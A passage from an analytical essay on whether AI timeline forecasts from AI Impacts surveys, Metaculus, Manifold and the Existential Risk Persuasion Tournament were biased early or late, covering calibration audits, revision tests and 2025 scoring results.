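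The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A commenter on the 2023 results noticed that this makes the scoring lopsided. If an AI does the task before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late, but if the date passes first, a defender can always say that a lab could have done the task and had other priorities. A list of settled milestones will therefore contain more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if the respondents had no bias.

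The worst known miss is too large to blame on that. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in the December 2024 round, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem in mathematics, like a Millennium problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd describes a Millennium problem as just one example of what would count. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

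The respondents had expected to wait about thirty years, but success came in less than two. A 50% date of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier success, about 4% by September 2026 if the chance was the same in every year. Events with a 4% probability sometimes happen, but this is a poor result for people who work on the technology.

The question's wording can't account for the error. If the more optimistic framing had shortened the wait by the same proportion as it did for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, the forecast date would still have been about 2045. Non-response can't plausibly account for the error either. The typical author could have expected a solution by 2026 only if nearly everyone who expected one soon had ignored the survey invitation.

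### Why a broad sample was late

Inviting everyone addresses differences between the respondents and their field, but not errors that the whole field shares. Even if everyone had responded, the survey would probably have produced much the same date for the mathematics problem.

Part of the explanation may be that a broad sample gives little weight to people who have followed a question closely. In the 2023 round, each person received four tasks at random, and each task drew about 250 answers. If the 2024 round worked in the same way, most of those who gave a date for the mathematics problem specialized in something else. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as experts in AI research but not in forecasting it. People who choose to spend their time on AI timelines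 may lean toward early dates, but they have also followed the subject closely, and a survey designed to reduce the influence of any such bias also reduces the influence of their knowledge.

Attention would not have been enough in this case. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. These experts were more hopeful than the conference authors, but many also expected a long wait.

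Self-selection may have made the forecasts slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and had lower scores on a common measure of publications and citations. Researchers at the leading companies see new models first, so if they are less likely to answer surveys, the results will lag behind what those researchers know. Nobody has measured how much this affects the forecast dates.

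Broad samples do not always err toward late dates. Forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 rounds, as had those for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. For much of that period, researchers seem to have thought their earlier forecasts for specific tasks had been too optimistic. The mathematics forecast also failed during two years of unusually fast progress, which would have made any group with late dates look inaccurate.

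But the miss weakens the usual way of estimating enthusiasts' bias, which treats the wider field as neutral. Suppose AGI researchers expect human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers do, as in the MIRI dataset. If the other researchers' forecasts turn out to be 10 years too late, the AGI researchers' forecasts will have been only 8 years too early, and so more accurate.

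## Metaculus forecasts about AI

AI Impacts sends its survey to researchers whether or not they care about timelines. By contrast, anyone can join the forecasting site Metaculus, and users choose which questions to answer, so self-selection could be strong. But Metaculus also scores its users, and it has resolved enough questions about AI to test whether the people who choose to answer them expect too much progress.

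### Who forecasts, and how the site combines their answers

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of technologies such as AI. Metaculus' FAQ describes a community "often inspired by altruistic causes". Metaculus lists six main subjects, including AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in advanced AI. The site therefore probably attracts a disproportionate number of people who already expect AI to matter.

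Good data on users' backgrounds are scarce. Metaculus surveyed its forecasters in 2023 and made the answers available to download, but the findings it highlighted were about the features people wanted. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, calls the users disproportionately technology-literate, which is plausible but not a measurement.

Users also choose which questions to answer. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed about 1,900 forecasters on the arrival of general AI, but only 14 on the death rate from infectious disease five years after that arrival. A 2023 Metaculus audit counted 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. That is about five forecasts per user, so most users can have answered only a small fraction of the questions.

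The community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose five users give 2030, 2031, 2040, 2045 and 2050 for the same milestone. The plain median is 2040. If the first two users have just updated their forecasts, and those count double, the median becomes 2031. The weighting keeps the prediction current, but it also gives more influence to people who follow the subject closely enough to update their forecasts. A median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts but doesn't correct a bias that most users share. The site also calculates the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50% to offset the crowd's usual caution.

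### Three early audits

Dillon's audit of July 2021 included 41 questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities added up to 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 occurred. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer developments would have been 2.5%.

AI milestones are not independent, and even a small correlation between them affects the result. If the questions were independent, the number of developments would typically vary by about three in either direction. An average correlation of only 0.05 would widen that to about five and raise the probability of such a low total to roughly 12%. All the forecasts also had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Forecasters tended to slightly overestimate how much would happen in the next few months, but this may not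 apply to forecasts about the 2030s.

The community's Brier score in this audit was 0.203, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect when giving the same probabilities. The lean appears in the sum of the probabilities and not in the score, as it did with the two invented forecasters of four milestones.

Dillon found a different problem in 16 questions that asked for a number, such as a benchmark score. Progress was faster or less safe than forecast in eight and slower or safer in the other eight, so the forecasts did not consistently err in one direction. But only two of the 16 answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where eight should have, so users were far too confident. Some misses had little to do with AI's abilities. In one case, demand from Bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips, and in others nobody seems to have attempted the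 task or submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

The second audit replied to a critic who had pointed out that the community prediction scored 0.237 on AI questions, close to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. On the critic's questions, even a constant forecast of 36.5%, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.232. Metaculus answered that these questions were a small subset. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd that gave the same probabilities as the community, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. On 88 questions with numerical or date answers, scored by a measure comparable to the Brier score, the community got 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every answer in the range as equally likely.

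The reply shows that the crowd was not guessing, but not that it was good at forecasting AI, since its score across all subjects at the time was better, at 0.126. AI questions may be harder. Metaculus was also assessing its own record, and it measured accuracy but did not check whether the forecasts tended to predict progress that was too fast or too slow.

The third audit tested whether forecasts were biased in one direction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of 111 AI questions with cash prizes, and by June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly. Most asked for a number, so each forecast was a range of values with probabilities attached. If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should be as likely to land near the top of the range as near the bottom. This was the case for all the questions taken together. But AI scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters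 expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than they expected. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

Enthusiasm for AI alone does not easily explain this pattern. People who lean towards fast progress should overestimate benchmark scores most of all, since those measure what AI can do most directly, but these forecasters underestimated them. The categories are imperfect, however. One computing question was about a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, many of which do little AI work, and the number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

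A mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, the people one might most suspect of predicting AI progress too early, answered an earlier series of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Their forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction on the 34 questions that had resolved by 2023. On the 11 of these that asked for a number, their average score was much better than the later tournament's, although the questions were different and may have been easier.

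### Why resolved questions look early

By the time of Dillon's audit, seven date questions had resolved. Six resolved earlier than users predicted, and five of those resolved before the date by which users gave them a 25% chance of resolving. The full set of 41 date questions shows a different pattern.

| Chance users gave of arrival by mid-2021 | Questions | Arrivals expected | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
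| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

For the 34 questions in the first two rows, the median date was still in the future, so any event that had already happened was early and none could yet be late. Four of the six early results came from those rows.

Only the seven questions in the last two rows allow a fair comparison, because only they could have turned out either early or late. Two resolved early and one resolved late. The other four were still open after their median date had passed, so they were late too. That makes two early and five late, whereas the raw count has six of seven resolved questions early.

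Five late results out of seven are weak evidence of over-optimism. Five or more late results would occur about 23% of the time if the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent. One of the open questions should perhaps already have resolved, which could change the count to three early and four late. But the method works for any set of date questions. It involves counting only questions whose median date has passed and treating those still open as late.

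### Questions resolved since ChatGPT

The limited newer evidence points less towards over-optimism. Spiro compared community predictions with outcomes on technology questions, a wider category than AI. Users' probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high on 16 questions that resolved before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 8 points too low on eight that resolved afterwards.

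The earlier lean is large and agrees with Dillon's finding. The later one may be due to chance, which would typically move the average of these eight questions by about 10 points if their errors were about as large as those on the site as a whole. At most, these figures support the conclusion that the old tendency to expect too much had shrunk or disappeared. Spiro suggests that users may have learned to correct for hype in the field they know best, but the questions may also have changed, or AI progress may have sped up.

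Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The question opened in July 2024 and resolved in December 2024. The median forecast was July 2026, with a 25% chance by June 2025. Because the median date has now passed, the result counts as early by the fair method, but only four people had made a forecast.

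The crowd's most popular AI questions provide evidence in the other direction. In 2023, the median date for a "weakly general" AI was January 2026. It later moved to 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Both dates passed, and the Metaculus question was still open in the second half of 2026. Because both forecasts were of the same event, they amount to little more than one case of the crowd predicting too early a date.

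### Have language models' errors spread to the crowd?

A crowd forecasts well when its members' errors cancel out. If many users ask the same chatbots for advice, they may start to err in the same direction, regardless of why they joined the site. Spiro tested for this in 2026.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, first gave probabilities for 568 questions that had already resolved. Their errors were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.77, so someone would learn little more from consulting all three than from consulting one. All three tended to give "yes" too high a probability.

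For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Spiro then compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023. The community predictions had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when news comes in, and the models' answers were often close to the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, a 10-point gap between a model's answer and the community prediction was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the model to 0.7 points towards it.

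The test therefore detected no spread of errors, but Spiro calculated that it would have detected an effect of the observed size only 23% of the time, and that a proper test would need about 500 questions. The timing was also a problem, because the second measurement came about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few users can have built it into their forecasting and the three models whose errors Spiro measured did not yet exist.

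Similar errors are also poor evidence of copying. On technology questions, the models' probabilities were 24.9 points too high on average. The crowd's were 25.0 points too high before ChatGPT, when users could not have learned the bias from the models. Spiro thinks the models learned it from human writing.

Users have much more reason to consult AI now. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that AI forecasters had come close to the accuracy of the community prediction by May. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws together 11 Metaculus analyses, found that professional forecasters were still well ahead. In the period Spiro studied, the crowd was far more accurate than the models, and a user who copied a model's forecasts would have lost points. Because that penalty has largely disappeared, Spiro's result from early 2023 is weak evidence of how independent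 users are today.

### The dates for general AI

Two questions from 2020 produce the dates that people usually quote as Metaculus' AGI timeline. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower bar. A single system must do four things:

- pass a basic Turing test, in which it converses well enough to be mistaken for a person
- solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
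- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for much more. A copy of the question on Manifold sets out the conditions in full. Again a single system must meet all of them:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which expert questioning is designed to expose it
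- assemble a complicated model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when connected to a suitable robot
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses.

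The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded the early medians in the table below. The later ones come from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Median for weak general AI | Median for full general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | (question not yet open) |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
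| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Most of the fall in these dates happened in about a year, between 2022 and 2023, although people often describe it as steady. In that year the date for weak AI moved almost 17 years earlier and the date for full AI about 26 years earlier. Both then moved later until June 2026, with some reversals, and moved earlier again in the second half of 2026.

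The weak question also shows how much a date can depend on the exact resolution conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 count by the business professor Ethan Mollick, in which separate models had already met three of the four conditions: GPT-3 had solved the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 had passed the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test. The remaining condition was the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. One trader on Manifold had bet against weak AGI arriving in 2025 because of that game and the rule that one system must meet every condition. A company gains little by training its best model to explore a video game from 1984, so the question may still be open because nobody has tried, as with some of the milestones in Dillon's audit. The late results on this question are therefore weaker evidence of over-optimism about AI than they first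 appear.

### What the revisions can show

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for full general AI, but how they change over time gives some evidence about whether they are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035 but expects to say 40% next year already has reason to say 40%. Forecasts will change with the news, but the increases and decreases should balance out on average.

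The same reasoning limits how often a large change should occur. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the chance that they will ever raise it to some higher figure *q* is at most

*p* ÷ *q*

Suppose Metaculus users in 2022 gave a 5% chance that full AI would arrive by October 2031. If they were calibrated, there was at most a one in ten chance that they would later raise it to 50%, because half of the events that reach 50% should happen, and only 5% of all events that start at 5% should. By 2023 they had raised it to 50%. Either something rare and surprising had happened, or the earlier forecasts had put the arrival of full AI too late.

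The 5% is invented. One jump can't distinguish between the two explanations, but repeated jumps in the same direction would favour the second, since each new surprise makes bad luck less plausible. A long series of moves towards earlier AGI dates would therefore suggest that a group's past forecasts had been too sceptical, even before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. One would expect the opposite error from enthusiasts.

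Median dates need more careful treatment than probabilities because they should move later when nothing happens. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median stays the same number of years away, so its date moves a month later each month. A median date that doesn't change is therefore a sign that news pointing to earlier AI is offsetting the passage of time.

On the weak question, Metaculus gave a 25% chance in December 2024 of arrival by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. September 2025 came without an arrival, which eliminated the first quarter of that probability. Half of the remainder lay before the old 62.5th percentile, around January 2028, so with no other news that should have become the new median, about 13 months later than the old one. Metaculus instead showed a median of April 2027, only four months later. By this rough calculation, forecasters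 had become more optimistic about AI over those nine months, even though their median date had moved later.

The same check gives a different result for the 2025 forecasts of full AI. The Metaculus median moved from April 2030 in February to October 2033 by mid-October. If forecasters had put about a 10% chance on full AI arriving in those eight months, its failure to arrive would explain a delay of only about a year. The other two and a half years reflect either a real loss of confidence or a change in who was forecasting.

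That loss of confidence did not last. The Metaculus median was still February 2033 in June 2026, but by early December, in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it was 15 April 2030, less than two weeks later than it had been in February 2025. Over those 22 months, the median had moved three and a half years later and then back again, and the expected wait had shrunk from 62 months to 40. Todd found that AI progress over roughly this period had outpaced the forecasts of nearly every group, so the 2025 shift to later dates looks like a mistake that the return to 2030 corrected.

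Reversals of this kind can be a sign of overreaction. Economists test for this by adding up the squares of the changes in a probability and comparing the total with the fall in uncertainty over the same period, where uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus the probability. The two should be equal on average for a forecaster who responds correctly to evidence. If the total is larger, some of the movement was noise. Across 199 AI questions on Metaculus up to March 2023, counting only the second half of each question's life, the squared changes added up to 0.022 on average, and uncertainty fell by an average of 0.014. The difference is consistent with overreaction, but it was not statistically significant.

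These tests all treat the community prediction as the view of one forecaster who changes their mind, but it comes from a changing group. The weak question had about 20 forecasters when it was new and 747 by 2023, and the recency weighting gave the newcomers extra influence. If many people who were excited by ChatGPT joined, the median could have dropped sharply without any existing user revising a forecast. Self-selection may therefore explain part of the sharpest change in the site's history. It is a less likely explanation for the move in 2026, because the full question had about 1,900 forecasters both before and after, so there can't have been many newcomers. However, the users who came back to update may have been those most impressed by recent progress.

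### Comparison with Manifold

Manifold has a different user base from Metaculus and a different method. Its users trade shares in outcomes with play money and can stake more when they think the price is wrong. They also choose whether to take part and which questions to trade on, but agreement between the two sites would at least suggest that the forecast dates don't depend on one community's habits.

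Measured the same way, Manifold's traders expected AGI at around the same time as Metaculus users, or slightly earlier. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus conditions, had an expected date of early 2036. The Metaculus median two months later was February 2033, but Manifold's figure is a mean, and the small chance of a very long wait pulls a mean later. In June, Metaculus users gave a quarter of their probability to dates before March 2029 and another quarter to dates after June 2041. Placing the four quarters of their probability at 2028, 2031, 2037 and 2055 gives a Metaculus mean of about 2038. The Manifold market was small, apparently with only 23 traders, so a difference of a year or two is not good evidence that the two groups disagreed.

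A busier Manifold market allows a more direct comparison. In March 2025, its traders gave a 29% chance that weak AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. The Metaculus forecast from December 2024 implies about 31% for the same deadline. The market also required industry experts to agree that AI had reached weak AGI, which may explain the difference.

This close agreement would be more reassuring if the two groups had worked separately. Manifold's question linked to the Metaculus forecast, so its traders could see that forecast before they bet. Metaculus users, in turn, read the work of prominent enthusiasts. In early December 2026, the Metaculus page on full general AI listed *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) among the reasons to expect an earlier date. The post, by members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its early timelines, argued that AI was already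 speeding up AI research and that systems better than the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasts from that group and from Metaculus may now rest partly on the same argument.

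## Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus users choose both the site and the questions they answer, so it is hard to separate their knowledge from their reasons for taking part. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose leaders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament that makes this a little easier. The institute recruited two groups by different standards, asked them the same questions about threats to humanity, rewarded them for persuading each other, and scored their short-run forecasts three years later. The superforecasters were recruited for their accuracy on geopolitical questions, while many of the domain experts worked on these threats because they already took them seriously.

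### Who took part

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so it ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table counts 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI.

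The institute recruited experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged them by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The institute selected 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, called this a convenience sample of people who wanted to spend four months on forecasting. He said they were perhaps younger than people usually imagine experts to be, and that some had links with effective altruism.

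About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The 42% covers all 80 experts, and the share may have been higher among the 32 AI specialists, given the movement's interest in AI. The experts were very different from the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, few of whom took a particular interest in the social impacts of advanced AI.

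Some selection probably worked in the opposite direction. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have declined because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both kinds of refusal would make the two groups look more alike than the populations they came from. Adding three very low estimates to 88 others would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking, but other people may have declined without explaining why. A four-month contest was also a less familiar commitment for an AI researcher than for a superforecaster, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

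### Stages and rewards

Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third stage, the institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risks, puts the total at 59 questions and the time participants typically spent at dozens of hours.

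The institute promised cash for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. It also gave prizes for persuasion to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Delayed payment does not work for questions about 2100, because few people would put in more effort for a small payment they will not live to collect. For these questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had discussed shortly before the tournament. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and closer predictions earned more.

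Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring encourages good forecasting. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions in three groups of 500. One group received no reward, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what a group believes, so it can't reveal an error that the whole group shares. And the tournament estimates that people usually quote are participants' own beliefs about the long run, which carried no reward.

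### What the two groups expected

In the tournament, an AI extinction meant that AI reduced the world's population below 5,000, and an AI catastrophe meant that it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers, which come from Hadshar's summary and Karger's interview.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
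| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 2% to 3% | 25% |
| Year when advanced AI arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| Year by which AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

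The experts expected advanced AI 14 years earlier than the superforecasters did, but this explains little of the gap in their risk estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed, so correcting for early or late timelines would leave most of it in place.

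The domain experts did not give high probabilities to every kind of disaster. Both they and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, on which scientists have good historical data, at about 0.004%. The AI experts' estimate of 3% was also not unusually high for their field. The median conference author in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 5%, though for a question that also covered outcomes nearly as bad as extinction. The experts' ties to effective altruism may have affected their views, but those ties don't seem to have produced an estimate far above that of AI researchers in general.

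Participants' dispositions still seem to have affected their forecasts. Those who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, even though an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war have little in common. Karger pointed out that these people may believe, perhaps correctly, that the world is fragile, or they may be pessimists, and that one can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to people whose estimates were low for every threat.

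The absolute size of these estimates is less certain than the gap between the groups. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning at about one in 300,000, and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up that left the rarest events off the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Nobody has repeated this with the experts or the superforecasters. Since both groups answered in the same format, the format alone is unlikely to explain why one gave higher estimates, but it could easily have raised the estimates of both.

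### What four months of debate changed

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the tournament was designed in the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone to good forecasts. That did not happen. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell only from twelve to eight. If each group had regarded the other as equally reliable, both might have moved to about 1.7%, the geometric mean of their initial forecasts. The experts moved roughly half of the way there, and the superforecasters moved slightly away from it. This result runs against the expectation that people with a personal commitment to a cause will be more stubborn, at least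 on this question.

That doesn't mean the superforecasters were closed to argument or that the experts were persuaded. Karger thought news during the tournament might have reassured the experts, and he warned against reading much into the change, although it was statistically significant. He considered the high dropout rate a serious problem for measuring how participants changed their minds, but not for the final estimates. The quality of the debate also varied. In one exchange, an expert relied on estimates from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were "one random philosopher's beliefs".

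Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They report, as evidence, that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern could also arise without such bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than today's has no reason to give unusual forecasts for the next two years.

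Their other piece of evidence, which is harder to dismiss, is that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-run estimates. People who mostly spend time with others who share their worries could easily make this mistake, because they would think those views are more common than they are. This distorted picture of opinion is a real effect of selection, but a person can misjudge what others think and still be right about AI.

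In reciprocal scoring, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This favours the lower estimates if people who predict opinion well also predict events well. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew from earlier tournaments. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who put the risk at 20% and assumed that others roughly agreed would miss the experts' median by 17 percentage points, while someone who put it at 0.01% would miss by about 3. If the score counts errors in percentage points, it therefore favours low estimates whatever the true risk is.

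### The scores in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how each group did on the 38 short-run questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, out of a total of 172. That total presumably counts each deadline separately. Four of the 38 questions concerned AI capabilities. Three were about performance on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

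| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes that occurred between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If they had been independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If all four count as a single surprise, the evidence favours it by only about 3 to 1. The true figure lies between the two, which is enough to prefer the experts on this subject but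 not to ignore the superforecasters.

On these questions, the domain experts, who had stronger ties to AI safety, underestimated AI progress. If joining the field had made them expect faster progress, that bias only offset part of a larger error in the other direction. The superforecasters underestimated progress even more, although they had no professional stake in AI. Their excellent forecasting record came from questions about elections, protests and prices, where predicting little change is usually right.

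Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Two climate questions and four AI questions are a small sample, but the results are what one would expect if people tend to enter a field because they have high hopes for its technology, and only some technologies meet those hopes.

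Across all 38 questions, these errors nearly cancelled out. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The similar overall scores of superforecasters and experts don't mean that they were equally unbiased about AI. The AI questions are more informative about that, even though there are few of them, because a group's success in forecasting hydrogen prices does little to offset a tendency to predict language model progress too late.

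Individual participants from both groups also failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the recent trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The medians also couldn't correct the tendency, shared by both groups, to predict that AI progress would come later than it did.

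### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute had hoped to use the short-run scores to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on the risks up to 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This test had little chance of finding bias on either side. Before the scores were known, Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were much alike. Similar forecasts get similar scores whatever happens, so the near-zero correlation is little evidence about which group was right about extinction. It does show that a good record over two or three years is a poor reason to adopt a forecaster's estimate for 2100.

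The next set of questions will resolve in 2030 and may show a clearer difference in accuracy between the groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. By early December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for full general AI was April 2030, so both figures already look low, especially the superforecasters'. However, the definitions differ, and the Metaculus forecast may be too early.

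### A longer debate between two camps

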